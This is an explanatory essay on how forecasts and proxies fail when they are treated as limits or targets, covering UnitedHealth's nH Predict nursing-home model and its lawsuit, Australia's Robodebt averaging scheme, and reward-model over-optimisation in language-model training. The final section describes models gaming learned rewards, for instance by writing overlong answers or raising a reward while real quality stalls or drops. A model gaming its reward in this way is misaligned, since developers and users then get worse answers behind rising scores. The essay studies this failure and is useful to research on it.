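The model, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and has since renamed it. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the model in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The model compares the patient with similar people in a database and produces a report on the patient's mobility and mental function. The report also estimates the therapy hours needed and the length of stay, and gives a target discharge date.

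The length-of-stay model's stated purpose is to help people plan. For example, a family that knows roughly when a relative will come home can have a ramp fitted in time. MedCity News (2018) described the model, before UnitedHealth bought the company behind it, as a way for clinicians to prepare a personalised care plan. UnitedHealth still calls it a care-support tool, and several former employees told STAT that they found it useful.

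The model is trained on how long earlier patients stayed, a proxy for how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the hospital cost model, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some people leave early because they can't afford to remain. Others may stay too long because the nursing home profits from it. So the model could predict past stays very well and still be wrong about what patients need. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the model's accuracy in practice.

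### From forecast to discharge date

In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer stopped paying. She lived alone, and according to her medical notes she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Walter's insurer was a naviHealth client other than UnitedHealth.

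Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The model predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date. Her stay lasted almost three months and cost nearly $40,000, which a judge ordered the insurer to pay.

STAT learned of such cases from records, lawyers, families and former employees, so its reporting doesn't establish how often this happened. But the former employees also described a general practice. After UnitedHealth bought the company, they said, managers told them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date, and questioned staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays. One training document included a response to use if a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave. Employees were to say that the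 model had compared the patient with similar people around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a patient refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's records individually. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

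These accounts are partly compatible. A physician could make every denial while the forecast determined when each case came up for review and what the coordinator recommended. The forecast would then work as a default, and its influence would depend on how closely the physicians reviewed each case. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept rejecting their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". UnitedHealth maintains that its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on the tool.

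### Why a good average makes a bad limit

Suppose a group of similar patients needs 17 days of care on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days and a normal distribution. No single forecast would be better than 17 days. If payment stops on day 17, about half the patients have already gone home, and the other half leave too early, by an average of 4.8 days. The first half's unused days don't help the second half. Australia's Robodebt scheme also went wrong by applying averages to individual benefit claimants.

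A later limit would help. As in the bakery example, the best limit depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missing day of care is three times as bad as an unnecessary day, the best fixed limit is about day 21, which covers 75% of patients, but the other quarter would still leave too early.

Unlike the baker, who has to choose a number before the customers arrive, the insurer doesn't need a fixed limit, because it can wait until day 17 and check whether the patient can walk. The forecast helps the insurer decide when to check and what to prepare, but it contains no information about an infection the patient caught on day 12.

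### Staff measured on agreement with the model

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set a target in 2022 for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the model predicted. In 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group. If the model predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was to keep their combined stays to less than 101 days.

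Chance alone makes this target hard to meet, even though it lets early departures offset longer stays, which a limit for each patient would not. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If their needs vary as in the example above and the forecasts are right on average, a case manager who lets everyone stay exactly as long as necessary will exceed the 1% target for a group of 27 about 44% of the time. Over a year, with about 580 patients, the chance of exceeding it is about 25%, compared with about 2% under the 3% target.

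The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a bad outcome for a patient improved the case manager's figures. If a patient with a 17-day forecast returns to hospital after three days, the case manager has 14 more days to share among the others.

Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. A spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors didn't apply it to individual patients' care.

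Patients tending to leave close to the predicted date is normally evidence of a good model. It is much weaker evidence once managers reward staff for making the two dates agree, because the staff may have produced the agreement themselves. This is Goodhart's law in Strathern's sense. The target also removes a safeguard, because it discourages case managers from asking for more time, and such requests alert the company that the model may be wrong about a patient.

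### What the 90% figure measures

The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing home care after less than three weeks, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

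The complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before federal judges. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but can't yet prove it. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the figure describes only the denials that somebody challenged.

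People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Some appeal because they have a strong case, but others with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can. The complaint puts the share who appeal at about 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

If both of the complaint's figures were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

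Better figures narrow the range only a little. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials of prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval for care) in 2023, and that insurers or reviewers reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed. If the reversal rate was 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. These figures cover all kinds of care, so they don't give the rate for nursing home stays either.

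The result of an appeal also doesn't reliably show whether the denial was right. A patient may win because they sent in new records or because the insurer didn't bother to defend a small claim. Upholding a denial doesn't prove it was right. Several of the named plaintiffs, including Lokken, lost appeals. One of them, Glennette Kell, won her first appeal and lost her second within about two weeks.

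The error rate of denials also differs from the error rate of the model. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* similarly notes that reversal rates don't correspond directly to statistical error rates. In the 17-day example, everyone still in the nursing home on day 17 needs to be there. If the insurer stops paying for all of them, every denial is wrong, even though the forecast is right on average and typically misses by less than five days. So even if 90% of denials really were wrong, the model wouldn't necessarily be a bad forecaster, because the company could have been using a reasonable forecast as a limit.

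Measuring the error rate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. They should apply Medicare's criteria to the records from the day of the decision, without seeing the model's forecast. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of prior authorisation requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The denials came just before naviHealth began managing nursing home care for UnitedHealthcare and covered many kinds of care, so 13% isn't an estimate of nH Predict's error rate. But it shows that the error rate among all denials can be far from the reversal rate among appeals.

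### What the Senate investigation found

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after a hospital stay. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer's denial rate for nursing homes was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

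The increase is relevant to the lawsuit because it began after naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. But it concerns requests to begin care, while the dispute over predicted discharge dates is about ending care. One current and one former employee told STAT that the company also used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. When STAT asked about this, naviHealth replied only that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

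STAT found another possible cause of the increase. Until November 2023, naviHealth's rules stopped front-line staff from approving care for several groups, including most people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to send these requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to employees. The company disputed that and said the cases were complicated enough to need a physician. Such rules could raise the denial rate without any forecast, so the Senate's figures don't show how much of the increase came from nH Predict.

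### When the forecast changes the stay

If insurers stop paying on the predicted date, many patients will leave on that date, and the forecast will look more accurate. This is an example of performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper of that name by Juan Perdomo and co-authors. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model we choose. Perdomo and co-authors let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on it, the model's average error in use is

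PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on a single case z. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model on new data won't change it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. But a stable model may not have the lowest possible error in use, and low error doesn't mean that the people affected are well off.

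In the nursing home example, the forecast of 17 days is off by an average of 4.8 days before anyone acts on it. If payment stops on day 17 and everyone still there leaves, the average error drops to 2.4 days, because half the patients now leave exactly when the model predicted. The error falls without any improvement to the model, and those patients lose care they needed.

The average stay also drops, to 14.6 days. If the company retrains the model on these stays and stops paying on the new date, about 65% of patients will leave too early, and the next forecast will be about 13.2 days. The forecast keeps falling towards the shortest stay that anyone needs, because recorded stays never exceed the previous forecast. Even a forecast of zero days would be perfectly accurate if it meant that nobody was admitted.

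Wouter van Amsterdam and co-authors showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that acting on a model's predictions can harm patients even when the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before, or better.

In one of their examples, a model predicts short survival for cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment.

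Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 40% of them survive for a given period, compared with 60% of the others. If doctors withdraw treatment from the first group, its survival rate might drop to 20%. A common test of a survival model measures how often it gives a patient who survived a better forecast than one who didn't, counting ties as half. The score would rise from 60% to 71% because the gap between the groups' survival rates has widened.

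Comparing predicted survival with actual survival would reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% and only 20% survive. But the comparison wouldn't show that withholding treatment caused the deaths, and retraining the model on the new data would make the discrepancy disappear.

Neither paper studied nH Predict, so applying them to it is an inference that depends on how closely discharges followed the forecasts and whether naviHealth added those stays to its database. There is some reason to think it did, since the database grew from about 4 million patients in MedCity News's 2018 article to 6 million in STAT's 2023 series. A spokesperson also told STAT that it included other Medicare Advantage members. But the company hasn't disclosed exactly where the records came from, and successful appeals would have lengthened some stays.

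If the inference is right, comparing predicted and actual stays can't show whether the model is safe to use. A better test would compare patients' outcomes after they left, such as falls and returns to hospital, with those of similar patients whose insurers didn't follow a predicted date.

### What the rules require

Medicare patients had some protection before these models existed. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about physical therapy in nursing homes, a judge ruled that each patient has a right to an individual assessment, and that the government can't let its claims-handling companies deny claims on the basis of unsupported blanket rules.

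A federal rule in force since January 2024 applies the same principle to software. Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the specific person's circumstances, and they may not rely on an algorithm that doesn't account for them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The agency repeated this in guidance to insurers in February 2024.

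California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, also from 2024, took effect in January 2025. It allows health insurers to use algorithms to review requests for care, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision also can't be based solely on group data, which would rule out ending a stay just because similar patients had gone home by then. The law probably doesn't apply to the plans in the Lokken case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

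These rules clearly forbid an automatic cut-off on day 17. They are harder to apply when a physician makes the decision after staff with a target have prepared the case, as naviHealth's former employees described. The physician's signature satisfies part of the rule, but regulators can check whether the physician really reassessed the case only if insurers record how long the physician spent on it and what was in the file. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), so a physician who sees the forecast first may be less likely to disagree with it.

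### The lawsuit in late 2026

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, on InsuranceNewsNet, quotes the judge's view that this was a matter of "basic contract principles". The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the company broke its promise about who would decide, and they could succeed without proving the forecasts inaccurate.

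In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to January 2017. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers internal analyses of nH Predict, what the company expected to gain from it, the performance reviews and pay of staff who made care recommendations, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. The company does not have to hand over the model's source code, rules or underlying data.

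The documents could show whether managers enforced the 1% target and whether denials clustered around the predicted dates. They are less likely to show how accurate the model was. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, ArentFox Schiff expects the documents to stay confidential, so the public may not see them.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations about the 90% error rate, the 1% target and the disciplining of staff. The complaint's paragraph about the target also alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion, so denying that paragraph isn't quite the same as denying that a target existed.

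The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence that month based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth is using it against the plaintiffs' argument that members paid too much for their plans because they didn't get the review they were promised.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. As of September 2026, the court also hadn't decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members in a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to ask for this and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. The court has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

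## Australia's Robodebt: averaged income treated as a debt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, including many who owed nothing. The scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, divided a person's annual pay evenly across the year and treated the result as correct unless the person could disprove it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, established in detail how this average decided the debts. UnitedHealth, by contrast, denies that a forecast average decided when its patients' care ended.

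### From a reason to ask to proof of a debt

Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what the recipient actually earned each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Recipients report their earnings to the benefits agency, while employers report annual pay to the tax office. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records.

barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of what happened next. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to give more specific pay information. Only then might the department raise a debt.

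The new scheme worked differently:

1. A computer compared the two records and found a mismatch.
2. The department sent the recipient a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the mismatch or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked for only part of it.
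4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

Officers no longer had to check the file or ask the employer before the department raised a debt. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

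The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on a benefit, earning nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. This person correctly reports no income while on the benefit, receives the full amount and owes nothing.

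The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income, each benefit payment should have been lower by

0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = $350.

Over 13 fortnights on benefit, the rule finds a debt of $4,550, or $5,005 with the penalty.

The average is correct, but an annual total doesn't show when the person earned the money. Someone else with the same tax record who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefit for 13 fortnights and reported no income would owe $4,550. A third person who earned the whole $26,000 while on benefit and reported none of it would owe $11,050, or the entire benefit if that was less, but the rule gives all three people the same $4,550 debt.

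Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who is on benefit all year, earns $600 every second fortnight and reports none of it is overpaid by $1,950. Their average income is exactly $300 a fortnight, so the rule finds no debt. Missed overpayments may partly offset false debts in the government's accounts, but this doesn't help the people who are given false debts.

Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who claim benefits for part of a year often have irregular incomes, so averaging was particularly unreliable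 for the people the department applied it to.

The department had evidence before the scheme began that averaging produced inaccurate debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. That figure includes differences of any size, so it isn't the share of people who owed nothing.

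### Treating silence as evidence

The main safeguard was that recipients could correct the figures, but in pilots with 2,600 people in 2015, about 60% didn't respond to the department's attempts to contact them. At that rate, about 520,000 of the planned reviews would end in averaging. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilots for the head of the department, but a manager blocked it.

People had many reasons for not responding that had nothing to do with owing money. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier and wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file, where many no longer lived. Those who got the letter needed old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their annual pay because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late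 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, but the department denied this. Neither figure shows how often the debts were wrong. Some letters that led to no debt may have been reasonable queries that the recipient resolved, and the department may have raised some debts only because nobody replied. As with the insurance denials that patients never appealed, finding out requires checking a random sample, here by comparing debts with payslips.

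Robodebt used the estimate by default, and usually only the recipient could change it. After heavy criticism in early 2017, the department added a manual step before averaging, but averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the following three financial years. Staff with only the annual figure could not work out fortnightly income any better than the computer could. To do better, they needed the payslips or employer records that officers used to request.

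### The promised savings

The May 2015 budget included a package of welfare measures expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this scheme. The Commission thought the plan was based on an assumption that a lot of money must be recoverable because hundreds of thousands of mismatches remained unreviewed. But a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files for those years, probably recovering most of the money owed.

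Senior staff judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved, so a false debt that somebody paid counted as much as a real one.

In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten quotes the Commission's final accounts. Running the scheme and winding it back cost an estimated $971 million. The net cost after estimated savings was $565 million, which puts the savings at about $406 million.

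### What lawyers and tribunals said

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In February 2015 a briefing to ministers said the plan would need new legislation. The version of the plan that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging. It said there would be "no change to how income is assessed" and that it needed no new legislation.

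As criticism grew in early 2017, a Social Services lawyer advised that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case that allowed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was then examining the scheme. Officials first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law.

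A month earlier, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had decided that averaging income was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal. It followed the tribunal's instructions in individual cases like this one but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which helped the department continue because other recipients couldn't easily learn of them.

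In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the government couldn't determine people's benefits by averaging their income. Nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it. The practice ended only after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged pay couldn't establish a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. The court's declaration in Amato's case confirmed that such an average couldn't prove a debt.

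### The defence that averaging was nothing new

Officials repeatedly defended averaging as a long-standing practice that they used only as a last resort. This was partly true, since the law allows averaging in limited circumstances and officers had used it before 2015.

The Commission answered that they had used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting the result was reliable. If someone confirms that their pay was the same every fortnight, the average is a good measure of what they earned in each one. Robodebt averaged income without that confirmation.

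Calling averaging a last resort doesn't answer the objection either. The pilots had shown that most people would have their income averaged, and a lack of better evidence doesn't make an average sufficient proof of a debt.

Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, told the Commission he had understood that averaging was an established practice. He said officials had told him so, but the Commission rejected that evidence as untrue. After an anti-corruption investigation cleared him, Morrison argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (March 2026) that the investigation's findings supported his evidence. The dispute is relevant to his conduct, but a long history of averaging wouldn't show that an average alone can prove a debt.

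### Refunds, compensation and corruption findings

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The Commission also heard evidence of harm from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

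People affected by the scheme had also brought a class action. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, an initial settlement led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The government also set aside up to $73.5 million for administration and legal costs, according to SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The Federal Court approved the agreement on June 23, 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of $3,800 each.

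The Royal Commission had referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption watchdog, which published its findings on March 11, 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The watchdog cleared the other four, including Morrison. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the watchdog didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

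### A fixed formula, with no learned model

Robodebt's fault was using an annual average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The system didn't use machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, so biased training data and an overly complex model can't explain the failure.

A better estimate wouldn't have solved this. Suppose the department had trained a model to estimate each person's fortnightly pay from their job, age and employer, and the model had reached the right conclusion about a debt for 90% of people. About 87,000 of the planned reviews would still have been wrong, and the people affected would have had more trouble seeing why, because a trained model is harder to check than an average.

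Either method could have helped with the older task of choosing which files an officer should examine. A mistake in that task wastes some of the officer's time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary letter. When the estimate is treated as the debt, the same mistake can cost a person thousands of dollars.

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Services Australia says the government has accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. European law gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions.

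Publishing the formula would probably have exposed the problem sooner, but the Ombudsman examined the scheme's rules in 2017 and still approved them. An auditor should also compare a random sample of the debts with payslips. The department itself found the problem in 2014, before it sent the first letter, by comparing the scheme's results with manual calculations.

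## Language model training: optimising against a model of human approval

Developers build one model that estimates how much people will like an answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher estimates. An answer can get a high estimate because it is good or because the first model overrates it, and training encourages both kinds of answer. Training can therefore amount to a search for the answers that the first model overrates most. Robodebt's formula was often wrong too, but the scheme did not search for the people it was most wrong about.

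### How approval becomes a score

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The gap between two scores is an estimate of how people would choose:

Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

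With equal scores, each answer has an even chance. If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

People can't judge every answer a language model writes during training, so the reward model estimates how much they would approve of each one, and that score becomes the objective. The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

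Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring answer is usually somewhat worse than its score implies, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, though it can still be real. With over-optimisation, the answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it precisely takes many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the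 gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers plotted the gold score against d, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. To calculate it, take the answers the optimised model writes and work out how many times more likely each one is than it was at the start. The average natural logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and d is its square root. These curves fitted the gain in the gold score, R:

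- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With a larger β, the gold score starts to fall sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

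For best-of-n, there is an exact formula for the distance. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 (the lowest score) and 1 (the highest). Choosing the best of n makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The average of log u among the chosen answers is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, and d is 1.35. The table shows the best-of-n curve's predictions for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

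| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a developer who generates 60,000 answers and keeps the top-scoring one gets a worse result, on average, than one who generates 16. Gao and colleagues' experiments went up to 60,000 answers. They had chosen the form of the curve using only results up to 1,000, so the larger experiment tested a prediction.

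Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in the gold score to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal effects, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will favour length, and the language model will learn to write answers that are longer than is useful. The researchers had seen models in other experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the shrinkage formula from the oil leases would apply, and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop.

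### What changed the curves

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but going over the same comparisons four times had no effect.

A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

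Developers often try to limit the damage with a penalty on drift. Instead of maximising the average score alone, they maximise

average score − w × KL,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without it. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

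Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

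Developers now also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This removes the need for a reward model, but the reward still differs from the goal. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 automatically checked tasks. The model's pass rate in evaluation rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 training steps, a gain too small to be statistically significant, and then stopped improving while the training reward kept rising. This is milder than over-optimisation, because the pass rate levelled off without falling, but a rising reward no longer indicated progress.

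### Why the shape of the errors matters

A drift penalty limits how far the language model moves on average, but that may not be enough if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. They study the case where X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

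Suppose that, for any large t, the reward model overrates one answer in t² by more than t points. It then overrates one answer in ten billion by more than 100,000 points, and overrates those answers by 200,000 points on average. If training makes the language model write such an answer once in 10,000 times, the average reward rises by about 20 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0013, because the other 9,999 answers are the same as before. With even rarer and more overrated answers, the language model could gain the same 20 points for a smaller KL penalty.

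If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a KL divergence of 0.0013 can raise the average error by at most 0.05 points.

Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed error creates this kind of loophole. The reward can grow without limit while the answers become no better, on average, than the original model's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead makes the true value grow without limit.

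These proofs show that good scores can hide bad results, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more likely to increase both the reward and the distance from the original model than to find a loophole that barely changes the model. They also tested two fairly small reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. A deliberate search for overrated text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of about 13, which is more than that of best-of-60,000 sampling.

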